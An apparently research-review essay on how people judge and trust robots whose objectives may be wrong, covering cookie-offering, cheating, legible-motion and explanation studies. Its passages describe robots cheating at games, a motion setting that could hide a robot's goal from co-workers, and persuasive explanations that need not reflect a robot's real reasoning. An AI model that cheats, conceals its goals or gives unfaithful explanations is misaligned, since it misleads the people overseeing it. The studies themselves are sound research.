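Drivers took advantage of the trust controller, and did so more as the merges went on. They gave way to the adaptive controller significantly more than to the trust controller, and about as much as to the influence controller. They trusted the adaptive controller significantly more than the influence controller (p = 0.013), but found it less comfortable and harder to anticipate than the trust controller. Mun and colleagues describe the adaptive controller as preserving trust, but this is true only relative to the influence controller, since its median trust rating was still two points below that of the trust controller.

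The results do not show that unpredictability is the only way to stop drivers from taking advantage. Real drivers might well give way to a predictably assertive car, but the study did not test this. The researchers tried such a car only in simulation, where the driver blocked it about as much as the accommodating one. That result was almost inevitable, because they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure of the car and aggressive when sure of it.

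The researchers also did not ask drivers why they gave way. Nothing in the experiment suggested to drivers that the car deserved to go first, and their ratings suggest caution more than agreement. The car may have changed what drivers expected it to do without changing what they wanted. If so, they would probably start blocking it again once they felt sure that it would give way. The adaptive controller's rule for switching back to influence relies on this assumption.

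## When do people keep using such a robot, and when do they refuse it?

Continued engagement means still using, delegating to or cooperating with a robot when one could stop. Slowing down for the merging car does not count, because drivers could not refuse to share a road with it. Stepping aside every morning for a delivery robot that the hospital has already bought does not count either.

People who have a choice may keep using a robot for reasons that have little to do with trust. A nurse might doubt a delivery robot's priorities and still send it for medicines because walking to the pharmacy takes ten minutes. Someone else might continue because the robot is entertaining.

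People also don't always do what they say they would. After the military missions, students only said how willing they were to take the robot along again. Players in the search game actually decided each round whether to add the robot's result to the team's score, although they couldn't swap the robot for another partner.

### Turning down a free cookie

Some of the best evidence of real refusals comes from a field experiment in *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024). The researchers put a Nao, a small humanoid robot, on a table in busy buildings at a New Zealand university. It held out a container of cookies, told passers-by they were left over from eating with friends, and offered them one. In half of the trials it also offered them $2 to eat the cookie. For comparison, a man in his twenties made the same two offers. The 224 people in the analysis did not know they were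 in an experiment or that a researcher was controlling the robot.

Another 466 people, all Americans, saw a photograph of the robot or the man online and said what they would do. The table shows the percentage of people who accepted. The researchers state the percentages for people who met the man in person, and the other percentages follow from their statistical model.

| Who made the offer | Cookie | Cookie and $2 |
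|---|---|---|
| Robot, in person (real decision) | 61% | 30% |
| Man, in person (real decision) | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, online (stated intention) | 53% | 40% |
| Man, online (stated intention) | 26% | 12% |

Adding money to the robot's offer halved the share of people who accepted it in person. Inverse planning suggests that people took the payment as a sign of some other objective, because having leftovers is a good reason to give cookies away but not to pay people to eat them. Of the 60 people the robot offered money in person, 28 gave a reason that the researchers classed as suspicion, such as a fear that the cookie was poisoned, compared with 7 of the 56 people offered just a cookie.

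The online participants also rated the robot's motives on a seven-point scale. When it offered money, their agreement that it had hidden reasons rose from 2.8 to 4.0, and their agreement that it had good intentions fell from 5.2 to 4.4. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, they were on average unsure whether it had hidden reasons.

The participants may have suspected someone other than the robot. Some pointed out that robots don't eat or have friends, concluded that a person had made the cookies, and distrusted that person. Others trusted the offer because it came from a machine. One wrote, "I don't think a robot would lie to me or have ill intentions." A nurse who dislikes the delivery robot's route might similarly blame the pharmacy rather than the robot.

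The acceptance rates leave out everyone who did not stop. Lebrun and colleagues counted 388 people who noticed the robot but walked on, more than three times the 116 people whose answers to it they analysed. Only 17 people ignored the man. Some of those who walked past the robot may not have realised it was talking to them, and others may have felt awkward about talking to it in public. Another 21 people took cookies without waiting for an offer, so they presumably weren't worried that the cookies were poisoned.

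All of these people were meeting the robot for the first time. The experiment shows that an unexplained motive can stop people from starting to cooperate with a robot. Getting them to give up a robot they already use may be harder.

### Handing over a decision

In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) studied whether people would let a partner with different goals decide for them. The 132 participants, most recruited through a university, played a doctor who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had 1 to 5 points each for profit, relationship with the doctor, and severity of illness. Participants had to collect as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least 10 points above the profit total. For each point they fell short of this margin, the clinic lost 10 percent of its clients.

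After choosing their patients, participants read a short description of a partner, either a person or an automated system, and saw the point totals for the partner's selection. They then kept their own selection or switched to the partner's. Half had a partner with aligned goals, which made the best possible selection under the rules. The other half had a partner that prioritised the wrong kind of points and missed the target.

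None of the 66 people with a misaligned partner switched. Of the 66 with an aligned partner, 39 did.

The misaligned partner had a bad plan as well as the wrong goals, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that people refuse partners because of their goals. Participants could see from the totals that the plan broke the rule and would lose them clients, so they had good reason to reject it whatever they thought of the partner's motives. The study did not include a partner with the wrong priorities and an equally good plan, which would have separated these two reasons.

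Twenty-seven people turned down even an aligned partner. The partner's goals matched the instructions, but not always the participant's own goals. Across the study, 42 people set themselves a different goal, usually to treat the sickest patients first. Those who put severity first gave up an average of about 7 of the 153 points available. For them, a partner that followed the instructions perfectly had the wrong objective.

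People sometimes delegated for reasons other than trust. Ten people with an aligned partner had already found the best selection themselves, and five of them switched even though switching could not change their score. In interviews, some participants said they had accepted a human partner's plan because they wanted to spare the partner's feelings, and some had considered the partner's chances of promotion.

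Courtesy of this kind may have helped the human partner. When the partner's goals were aligned, 24 people accepted the human's plan and 15 accepted the automated partner's. People probably did prefer the human, although Lee found no significant difference (p = 0.150). Lee's test compared only the numbers who accepted and ignored those who did not. If each group had 33 people, comparing the shares who accepted gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the test.

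The choice determined the participant's final answer, but the patients and partners were fictitious, the automated partner was not a robot, and each person chose only once. Nobody had to decide whether to keep working with a partner whose priorities had gradually become clear.

### One failure, then another

Repeated experience plays a larger part in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025). Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and then failed. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

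After each task, the researchers asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar one. Ninety percent said yes after one failure, and 63 percent said yes after two.

Average trust fell by about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while the share of people willing to continue fell by 27 percentage points. Trust was 65 before anyone had worked with the robot, 65 again at the end of the first task, and 61 at the end of the second.

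This may be because people could only answer yes or no. If many were only just willing to continue after the first failure, a small loss of trust could have changed their answer. People may also have been counting failures. Several who said no after the second failure mentioned "two errors in two simple tasks", while those who said yes often felt that the apology justified one more try.

Participants also considered how useful the robot's help was. When asked which task they would give it in future, 77 percent chose fetching bricks. They reasoned that carrying things is hard work, so even imperfect help is useful, and that the robot could correct a wrong delivery on its next trip. Those who preferred counting said that a second check would easily catch a wrong count, whereas a wrong delivery might mean redoing the work.

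These answers were stated intentions. Naderi and colleagues say the second task followed if a participant agreed to continue, but they report trust ratings from all 30 people throughout, so saying no seems to have had no consequences. Every failure also came with an apology and a request for another chance, so it is hard to tell how many people would have continued without the apology and request.

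The percentages may not apply to a robot that seems to have a different objective, because these failures did not suggest one. Giving a robot another chance makes sense if it might do better next time, and people in the betting study did regain confidence after seeing the robot succeed. But a robot that took the crowded corridor to save time will take it again if nothing changes. In Nagy's coin game, a robot that kept its coins reduced people's willingness to work with it again more than one that found none.

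### Robots that cheat

An apparent motive can also make a robot more interesting. Short, Hart and colleagues tested this at Yale University in 2010. A humanoid robot called Nico played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each participant. It played fairly with some people, but with others it cheated in three rounds that it had lost or tied. It either just announced that it had won or also changed its hand to the winning sign.

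According to Hart's summary in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, a university lecture, people who played the fair robot were bored. Players took the false announcement of who had won for a malfunction, but they saw the changed hand as cheating and became more engaged. The announcement could have been a mistake, whereas changing the hand made sense only as a way to win.

Engagement here meant how much people talked to the robot. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) used the same measure with 80 people, who each played 30 rounds. In two of the rounds it lost, the robot changed its hand to win, swore, insulted the player, or paused to stretch its hand.

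| What the robot did in two rounds | Share of the player's words spoken in those rounds |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35% |
| Insulted the player | 15% |
| Swore | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

People talked no more than usual in the two rounds out of 30 when the robot stretched its hand, but about five times as much as usual when it cheated in those rounds instead. They also rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than any of the other robots.

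However, people who talk more to a robot do not necessarily want to keep using it. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating more often made them angry, confused or surprised. One player complained of the robot's "unreadable expression and smug attitude". Some of the extra talk may well have been protest. The number of rounds was fixed, so talking more did not mean playing longer. Yasuda and colleagues asked whether people would like to play again but do not report the answers.

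They also describe a 2015 experiment by Litoiu and colleagues in which the robot changed its hand to win, lose or tie. People were most likely to treat it as having a mind of its own when it cheated to win. The effect apparently depended on whether the robot stood to gain from breaking the rules.

An earlier follow-up, *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), compared a cheating robot with a cheating person. The 179 people in the analysis watched videos of the board game Battleship. To cheat, the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called a hit a miss. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the robot's trustworthiness at 5.63 when it played honestly and 2.36 when it cheated. They rated the robot slightly more intelligent when it cheated (5.22 compared with 4.95), but rated a human cheat slightly less intelligent than an honest human player.

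People can therefore find a robot cleverer and much less trustworthy at the same time. Ullman and colleagues suggest that cheating was surprising in a robot, and that the effect on perceived intelligence might not last over repeated encounters. Participants only watched, so the study did not measure whether people would keep using the robot or whether they said they would.

### Staying, checking or leaving

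A person who doubts a robot can keep using it but check its work, rather than rely on it fully or give it up. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how long the checking takes.

Suppose a correct delivery saves the nurse 10 minutes and a wrong one that nobody notices costs 20. Checking takes 2 minutes and catches every error, but the nurse then has to fetch the medicine and saves nothing. If *p* is the probability of a wrong delivery, the average time saved per delivery is:

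- 10 − 30*p* minutes without checking
- 8 − 10*p* minutes with checking
- 0 minutes without the robot

The nurse's best choice is to rely on the robot when *p* is below 10 percent, check it when *p* is between 10 and 80 percent, and stop using it when *p* is above 80 percent. If checking takes 9 minutes instead of 2, it is never the best choice, and the nurse should rely on the robot when *p* is below 33 percent and stop using it when *p* is higher.

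This fits some of the behaviour in the experiments. Students building the wall were willing to tolerate errors that were easy to catch or correct. Passers-by could not easily check a suspicious cookie, so in practice they could only eat it or refuse it. The doctors could freely check their partner's totals, and nobody accepted a plan that broke the rule.

Unlike a random fault, a mistaken objective causes trouble only in particular situations. A delivery robot that always prioritises speed goes wrong only when the faster corridor is the crowded one. A nurse who understands this can use the robot at night, when both corridors are empty, and might send a porter instead at visiting time. Someone who has only noticed that the robot sometimes gets in people's way may stop using it altogether.

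People weigh more than time and errors. The players who took revenge on Echo for its broken promise gave up points to do so, and some of the doctors delegated out of kindness. A nurse might refuse a useful robot because it seems to put the pharmacy first, or keep a mediocre one because the patients like it.

The evidence suggests that people tend to keep using a robot when its help is valuable and its failures are few or easy to fix. They tend to check it when errors are likely but take little effort to catch. They are more likely to stop using it when failures repeat, or when it seems to have a motive they can neither explain nor check. The evidence about motives is the weakest, because it comes mainly from people refusing a stranger's offer.

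None of these experiments followed people for weeks or months. The cookie encounters lasted about two minutes, and even the construction sessions lasted no more than two hours. Naderi and colleagues call for field studies lasting days to weeks. Over longer periods, the novelty of a cheating robot would probably wear off, and nurses might learn when a delivery robot's priorities matter. The hospital might also cut the number of porters, and continued use would then be weak evidence of what the nurses wanted.

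The hospital staff in Mutlu and Forlizzi's fieldwork had to work with a delivery robot, but the research was about workload and interruptions, not what staff thought the robot was trying to achieve.

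## Can a robot's movements show its goal clearly enough to help?

Staff might misjudge a delivery robot less often if its movements revealed its goal early, but efficient movements often don't. For example, when a robot arm reaches straight for one of two cups side by side, an onlooker may not know which one until the arm is nearly there.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties of movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient route. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the start of the movement. An arm reaching for the left-hand cup is more legible but less predictable if it first swings out to the left instead of going straight to the cup. Their experiments supported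 the idea that the two properties can conflict.

### What a bend in the path reveals

An observer can infer a destination in much the same way as the nurse inferred an objective from a choice of corridor. Dragan and Srinivasa set out the calculation the same year in *Generating Legible Motion*:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−(cost so far + lowest cost to finish)) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from the start)

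This compares how efficiently the robot can reach a goal by way of its path so far with how efficiently it could have gone there directly. The more of a detour the path is for a goal, the less likely the observer thinks that goal is. The observer then rescales the results, as with the corridors.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and could be heading for a left goal at (−1, 4) or a right goal at (1, 4), which seem equally likely at first. Each path has a penalty of five times its length. A robot going straight to the left goal passes through (−0.25, 1). If it continues to the left goal, its total penalty is the same as for the direct route there. If it goes to the right goal instead, its total penalty is 0.79 higher than for the direct route there. The left goal therefore has a weight of 1 and the right goal a weight of e^−0.79 = 0.45, so the probability of the left goal is 1 ÷ 1.45, or 0.69.

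If the robot instead bends its path through (−0.75, 1), it adds 0.69 to the cost of reaching the left goal and 3.00 to the cost of reaching the right one. The weights become 0.50 and 0.05, so the left goal's probability is 0.91. The whole path is only about 3 percent longer.

But the bend makes the path less predictable. In the model, an observer who knows the goal expects each path with probability proportional to exp(−cost), which makes the bent path half as likely as the straight one.

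To score the legibility of a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) can be the time remaining. A rough version for the example checks each path at heights 1, 2 and 3, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Path to the left goal | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Weighted average |
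|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Bent | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Most of the benefit comes early. By height 3, an observer can tell where the robot is going on either path.

### When exaggeration backfires

This formula puts no limit on how much a robot can exaggerate its movements. The cost so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when the observer rescales the probabilities, and a wasteful detour never makes both goals less likely at once. A real observer might decide that the robot was malfunctioning or going somewhere else. The formula can allow for this if the observer also considers "neither goal", with a fixed weight of 0.05.

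| Path passes through | Extra length | Left goal (two options) | Left goal (with "neither" as an option) | Neither goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.25, 1) | 0% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| (−0.75, 1) | 3% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| (−1.5, 1) | 17% | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The small bend still helps, but the large one makes the observer think that the robot is probably going to neither goal.

People reacted in a similar way when Dragan and Srinivasa showed them videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. The 297 people in the analysis each saw one of seven paths and stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the goal. Their scores, which combined speed and accuracy, were highest when the researchers capped the path's cost at 40. Raising the cap to 320 did not improve them.

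In a follow-up study, 90 people saw only the first half of a robot's path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and they believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore recommend limiting how far a robot may depart from the expected path. Without a limit, a movement meant to reveal the robot's goal may suggest a different goal.

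Exaggerating a movement cannot help when three goals are in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one. Any bend would point towards one of the others, so the straight path is already the most legible. The most legible path may also pass closer to obstacles than people expect. A delivery robot that signalled a turn by moving close to a row of beds might look careless.

Newer methods control how much a robot exaggerates its movements. They use diffusion models, which generate a path by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained one with a setting that runs from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (legible). They suggest that ambiguity could be useful against an adversary, but the same setting could hide a robot's goal from the people it works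 with.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, made a robot exaggerate its movements only when its goal would otherwise be unclear. Their program draws an ellipse around the route. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its movements. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. Both teams scored the paths mathematically and did not test whether people understood them.

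### Showing people that the robot has understood

Some robots have no destination of their own and have to guess where a person wants them to go. In shared autonomy, for example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If the person cannot tell whether the guess is right, they have to keep steering.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot whose movements reveal its guess. At each step, it chooses the movement with the highest score:

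score = closeness to the guessed goal + λ × [log P(movement | guessed goal) − log P(movement | most similar alternative)]

The bracketed term is large when the movement would make sense for the guessed goal but not for any other. A higher λ gives this term more weight, so the robot moves more legibly but less directly.

Twenty people tried the method in a simulation, steering a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants answered whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which target they thought it had inferred. The first question measures perceived objective understanding, the extent to which a person believes the robot has understood the objective it was given. Participants later rated how intuitive the robot was and how well they had collaborated with it.

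| | Standard help (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people said that the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Trials in which people named its inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With standard help, people did little better than chance at naming the target. Medium legibility solved most of this problem. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the highest setting and preferred the medium one, even though the robot's movements were slightly less clear.

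The study does not show whether people could tell if the robot had understood them. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the robot's guess was right, so some people who said it had misunderstood them may have been correct.

Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. The researchers compared standard help with a low level of legibility (λ = 1). Legible motion raised ratings of intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and of collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. People's joystick input also fell by 27 percent, but the task took 12 percent longer (11.1 seconds compared with 9.9).

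The fall in joystick input suggests that people were relying more on the robot, although little was at risk if it chose the wrong box. Liu and colleagues did not ask about trust, and for safety reasons they did not stop the real arm to ask what people thought it had understood. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, however, Dragan (2015) studied people collaborating physically with a robot and concluded that predictable and legible motion improved their performance and increased their trust and comfort.

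### Showing what the robot is not trying to do

Someone who suspects a robot of bad intentions may care less about where it is going than about what it might do on the way. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a robot cleaning a building where someone keeps valuables and expects the robot not to steal them. They represent this expectation as a list of actions the robot must not take in certain situations, and propose two ways for the robot to show that it will comply.

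One approach is legible avoidance, in which the robot visibly steers clear of breaking the expectation. A program first calculates how useful each action would be to a robot whose only aim was to break the expectation. The real robot then chooses the actions least useful for that aim, as long as it still does its own job well enough. In the example, it moves away from the room with the valuables as early as possible, even if the route is longer.

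The other is preemptive commitment, in which the robot first makes itself unable to break the expectation, for instance by locking the door to the room before it starts cleaning.

Rani and colleagues tested both on 30 people, who watched simulated robots move around a grid. Participants played caretakers protecting a valuable item from a robot that an unknown person had sent for unknown reasons, and they could stop it at any time. Each person saw one robot take the most efficient route, one use preemptive commitment and one use legible avoidance. They rated each robot on a seven-point scale.

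| | Efficient route | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to harm the item | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Hiding its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Predictability | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Participants who stopped the robot | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Legible avoidance did significantly better than both alternatives on the first three measures, but overall trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.127). One reason may be that people were not very suspicious of any of the robots, so reassurance could make only a small difference. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest change in trust.

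Only preemptive commitment guarantees the item's safety, yet twice as many people stopped that robot as stopped the efficient one. Rani and colleagues suggest this was because it had to go near the item first. People may therefore mistake a precaution for a threat, though the numbers are too small to be conclusive. Legible avoidance could lead to the opposite mistake, because a robot that meant to steal the valuables could also begin by moving away from them.

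### What a clear path leaves unclear

Legible motion would not answer the nurse's question about the delivery robot. Both corridors lead to the same ward, so the robot could make its destination obvious without revealing how it weighs speed against disturbing people. It could show early which corridor it was about to take, giving people time to step aside, but they still would not know why it chose that corridor. If it took the long corridor only for the smoother floor, moving more legibly could mistakenly make it seem considerate.

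To reveal those weights, the robot would have to act in situations where different weights lead to different behaviour, like the traffic examples that taught people a car's objective. A version of legible avoidance might help. For example, the robot could wait in a doorway to let people pass, which a robot that prioritised speed would avoid. Rani and colleagues tested only whether a robot seemed likely to harm an item, so it is unclear whether people would learn about its priorities this way.

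People in a corridor may also need to know which side a robot will pass on, which is more immediate than its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that signal their passing side with robots that signal their goal. The researchers expected the passing side to be easier to infer.

Even a robot's destination is hard to show when there are many possibilities. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robot arms reach for one of five evenly spaced objects or one of 20 cluttered ones. The arms paused along the way so participants could guess the target. With both legible planning methods tested, guesses were significantly further from the correct object in the cluttered scene.

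Some of this decline was inevitable, because 20 objects give people more ways to guess wrong. The method designed for clutter did better than the other in the cluttered scene, but the two did about equally well with five objects. A robot that moves legibly in a tidy laboratory may therefore be much harder to read when working at a crowded hospital trolley. Many participants also found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother movements, and many of these participants suggested straight lines.

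Where people stand also matters. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) found that how well people identified a robot arm's target depended on their viewing angle and on how much of the movement they had seen. A bend in the movement that is obvious to one member of staff might be hard for another to see.

A robot can make its goal clear and still alarm people. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) warns that jerky movements or sudden changes of plan can violate people's expectations even when the goal is obvious. It recommends that robots use other signals when their movements remain ambiguous, but not as a substitute for moving intelligibly.

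### Catching a robot with the wrong goal

Suppose somebody has told the robot in the two-goal example to go to the goal on the right and is 90 percent sure that it will, but it heads for the one on the left. By height 1, a straight path should raise the probability they give to the left goal from 10 to 20 percent, while the bent path should raise it to 53 percent. By height 2, the figures are 50 and 79 percent. Legible motion would therefore give them more time to stop the robot.

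They would also rightly trust the robot less. A researcher who looked only at average trust might conclude that legible motion had failed, when it had helped people notice a robot that did not deserve their trust.

There is little evidence that showing a robot's goal through its movements helps in practice. Liu and colleagues did not specifically test cases in which the robot was confident but wrong. They warn that legible help, where the robot's movements make its goal clear, could make such errors more noticeable but also harder to ignore. In their design, a robot that is confident and close to its guessed goal reduces the person's share of control from 60 percent to as little as 20 percent. A person might therefore notice a mistake sooner but find it harder to correct.

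Legible motion can expose a wrong goal only if the robot exaggerates its movement towards the goal it is pursuing. This may not happen in robots like those that picked up a familiar object even though their internal activity identified the requested one. If a separate program used the request to exaggerate the start of the movement, the arm would first seem to be heading for the correct object, and people would have less time to notice that it was reaching for the wrong one.

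## Do explanations preserve trust, and should they?

Instead of relying on its movements, the delivery robot could tell the nurse that it chose the crowded corridor because patients are asleep beside the other one. If that is true, the nurse ought to trust it again, but a robot that was only saving time could give the same explanation.

### A river that had dried up

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox and colleagues tested how an explanation affects trust in a robot that pursues the right goal by an unexpected plan. Eighty-two people, mostly students, each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies that a helicopter was due to drop. On the way they counted barrels that might have been bombs. The researchers showed them a route that crossed a river by bridge, told them to keep strictly to it because the pilot was relying on it, and had them complete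 it once with the robot.

In the real mission, the robot turned off this route before the river came into view. It had been giving half of the participants short spoken updates, and it now announced a faster route "because the river had dried up". It never spoke to the other half. At the riverbed, some people in each group read on the screen that they had arrived two minutes early, while the others read that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

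Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale four times during the mission. On average, the robot that explained itself scored 5.1 and the silent one 4.3. The silent robot's ratings fell when it left the route, while the explaining robot's held steady. The gap was 1.2 points just after the turn, 1.0 just before people learned the result, and 0.8 afterwards.

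After learning the outcome, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to soften the effect of a failure, but they found no three-way interaction between explanation, outcome and time (p = 0.445). Failure seemed to lower ratings by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, although groups of about 20 people are too small to rule out a modest difference.

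In the failed missions, the robot's explanation also turned out to be wrong, because the riverbed had not fully dried out. There is no sign that people rated a robot that misinformed them lower than one that said nothing, though it would have been reasonable to do so.

People who listened to the robot reported no more workload than people with the silent robot, and they counted the barrels about as accurately.

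The robot that explained itself also talked more. This may have earned it some trust, but it is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the robot's updates had no effect on ratings during the practice run, when everything went to plan. The experiment cannot show whether people responded to the reason the robot gave, the promise of a faster route or just the warning that it was about to turn.

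The explanation raised ratings of ability and integrity but had no significant overall effect on benevolence (p = 0.387). This makes sense because the robot changed its route, not its goal. People might have thought a robot that left its path was lost or unreliable, but they had no reason to think it was working for somebody else. In the later experiment by Kox and colleagues, the partner explained that it had put speed before safety, and benevolence was the rating that fell.

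People whose mission succeeded rated the robot's benevolence 0.8 points higher on average than those whose mission failed. But the two groups' ratings already differed before the robot left the route, when nobody could have known how the mission would end. Chance differences between the people in each group may therefore explain much of the result. The difference was largest after the outcome, so the outcome may still have had some effect.

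The overall averages for success (5.0) and failure (4.4) are also hard to interpret, because three of the four ratings came before the result. The 1.6-point gap in the final rating is better evidence.

### When a robot refuses

People have more reason to doubt a robot's objective when it turns down a request than when it takes a different route. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game in which some fires took both the player and a robot to put out. For 30 seconds halfway through, the robot refused to come. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout.

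| Robot's reply | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Gave its reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Unlike the explanation about the river, this one did not prevent the initial fall in trust. Players who heard it still had a fire they could not put out alone. But their trust recovered almost completely, and at the end it was significantly higher than the other players' trust (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later consider the reason for it.

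A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation preserved trust. Scores fell by 6.4 points on average among players who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.8 among those who heard the reason. The researchers emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size.

The robot really was helping someone in both versions, but the players did not know this. If the robot had invented the evacuee, the players would have had the same experience, and their trust would presumably have recovered just as well.

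In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025), people could tell whether a robot's refusal was right. The analysis covers 55 volunteers from two US Navy centres, who read about two warehouse robots. Both moved pallets on command until a remote worker told each to put one in front of an emergency exit. One robot obeyed. The other apologised, said that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations, and left the pallet where it was. Each participant rated both robots.

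| Measure | Robot that obeyed | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance (0 to 5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Moral trust (0 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| General trust in robots scale (1 to 11) | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| "Trustworthy" (0 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All five differences were significant. Participants rated the robot that refused as slightly less predictable, as they had in an earlier study by the same researchers, but this time ratings varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. They wanted a way to monitor its decisions as much as they did for the obedient robot, so they were not ready to leave it unsupervised.

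In this study, people placed more trust in the robot that deserved more. But no robot refused without giving a reason, so the results cannot show how much of the extra trust came from the explanation and how much from the decision to refuse. The refusal was also always correct. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that a robot that sometimes refused without good cause might be less trusted than one that always obeyed.

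### The robot's word against a person's memory

*Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could not check what a robot told them, whereas readers of the warehouse story knew where the emergency exit was. Each of 98 participants watched an experimenter put three coloured balls into three boxes. While the participant filled in a questionnaire outside the room, the experimenter secretly swapped two of the balls. The participant then asked Pepper, a humanoid robot, to find the balls in a certain order, and Pepper pointed to a box for each one.

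To someone who remembered the old arrangement, a robot that pointed to the correct box would seem to have misunderstood the request. When this happened, Pepper told 50 participants that their belief about the balls was mistaken and went along with what the other 48 believed.

Only 8 of the 50 people accepted the correction. On average, trust in the robot that corrected people did not differ significantly from trust in the one that went along with their mistake, either in its performance (p = 0.436) or morally (p = 0.753). The eight who accepted the correction rated the robot about 1.7 points higher on moral trust than the 42 who did not. People who already trusted the robot were probably more likely to believe it, so this difference doesn't show that accepting a correction increases trust. Some of the eight said that they generally trusted technology to be precise.

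Pepper was right, so most people trusted it too little. But their doubt was reasonable, because they had watched the balls go into the boxes and could not look inside again. Some were suspicious when Pepper contradicted them, and some trusted the experimenter more. Several said Pepper should have explained what might have happened. One suggested it could say it had seen the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. People would then have understood how Pepper knew where the balls were and why they themselves did not.

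Much of the difference between the two studies probably arises because the warehouse robot's explanation referred to a fact that readers already had, while accepting Pepper's explanation meant disregarding something people had seen for themselves.

### Trust that goes up and trust that goes down

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should aim for "justified trust", meaning that people's trust is calibrated and they have enough information to understand the robot's behaviour. By this standard, an explanation should preserve trust when the robot's plan is sound and lower it when the robot has the wrong objective.

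An explanation can do this only if a robot with the wrong objective would be less likely to give it. In the earlier example, one trip down the short corridor left the nurse 55 percent sure that the robot was trying to be fast. Suppose the robot then says that patients are asleep beside the long corridor. If a considerate robot would say this 90 percent of the time and one trying to be fast would say it 10 percent of the time, the nurse's belief in "be fast" should fall to 12 percent. If both would say it equally often, her belief should stay at 55 percent, even if she finds the explanation reassuring.

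Robots that explain themselves using large language models may be closer to the second case. Mazzola and colleagues warn that such explanations can be convincing without reflecting the robot's internal reasoning. That is a good reason to prefer explanations that people can check, as the nurse could still do by walking over to see whether anyone is asleep.

Researchers can't distinguish a helpful explanation from an empty one by looking only for higher trust. For example, if a hospital tried two explanations and asked staff to rate their trust in the robot out of 7, both explanations could raise the ratings even if only one was helpful.

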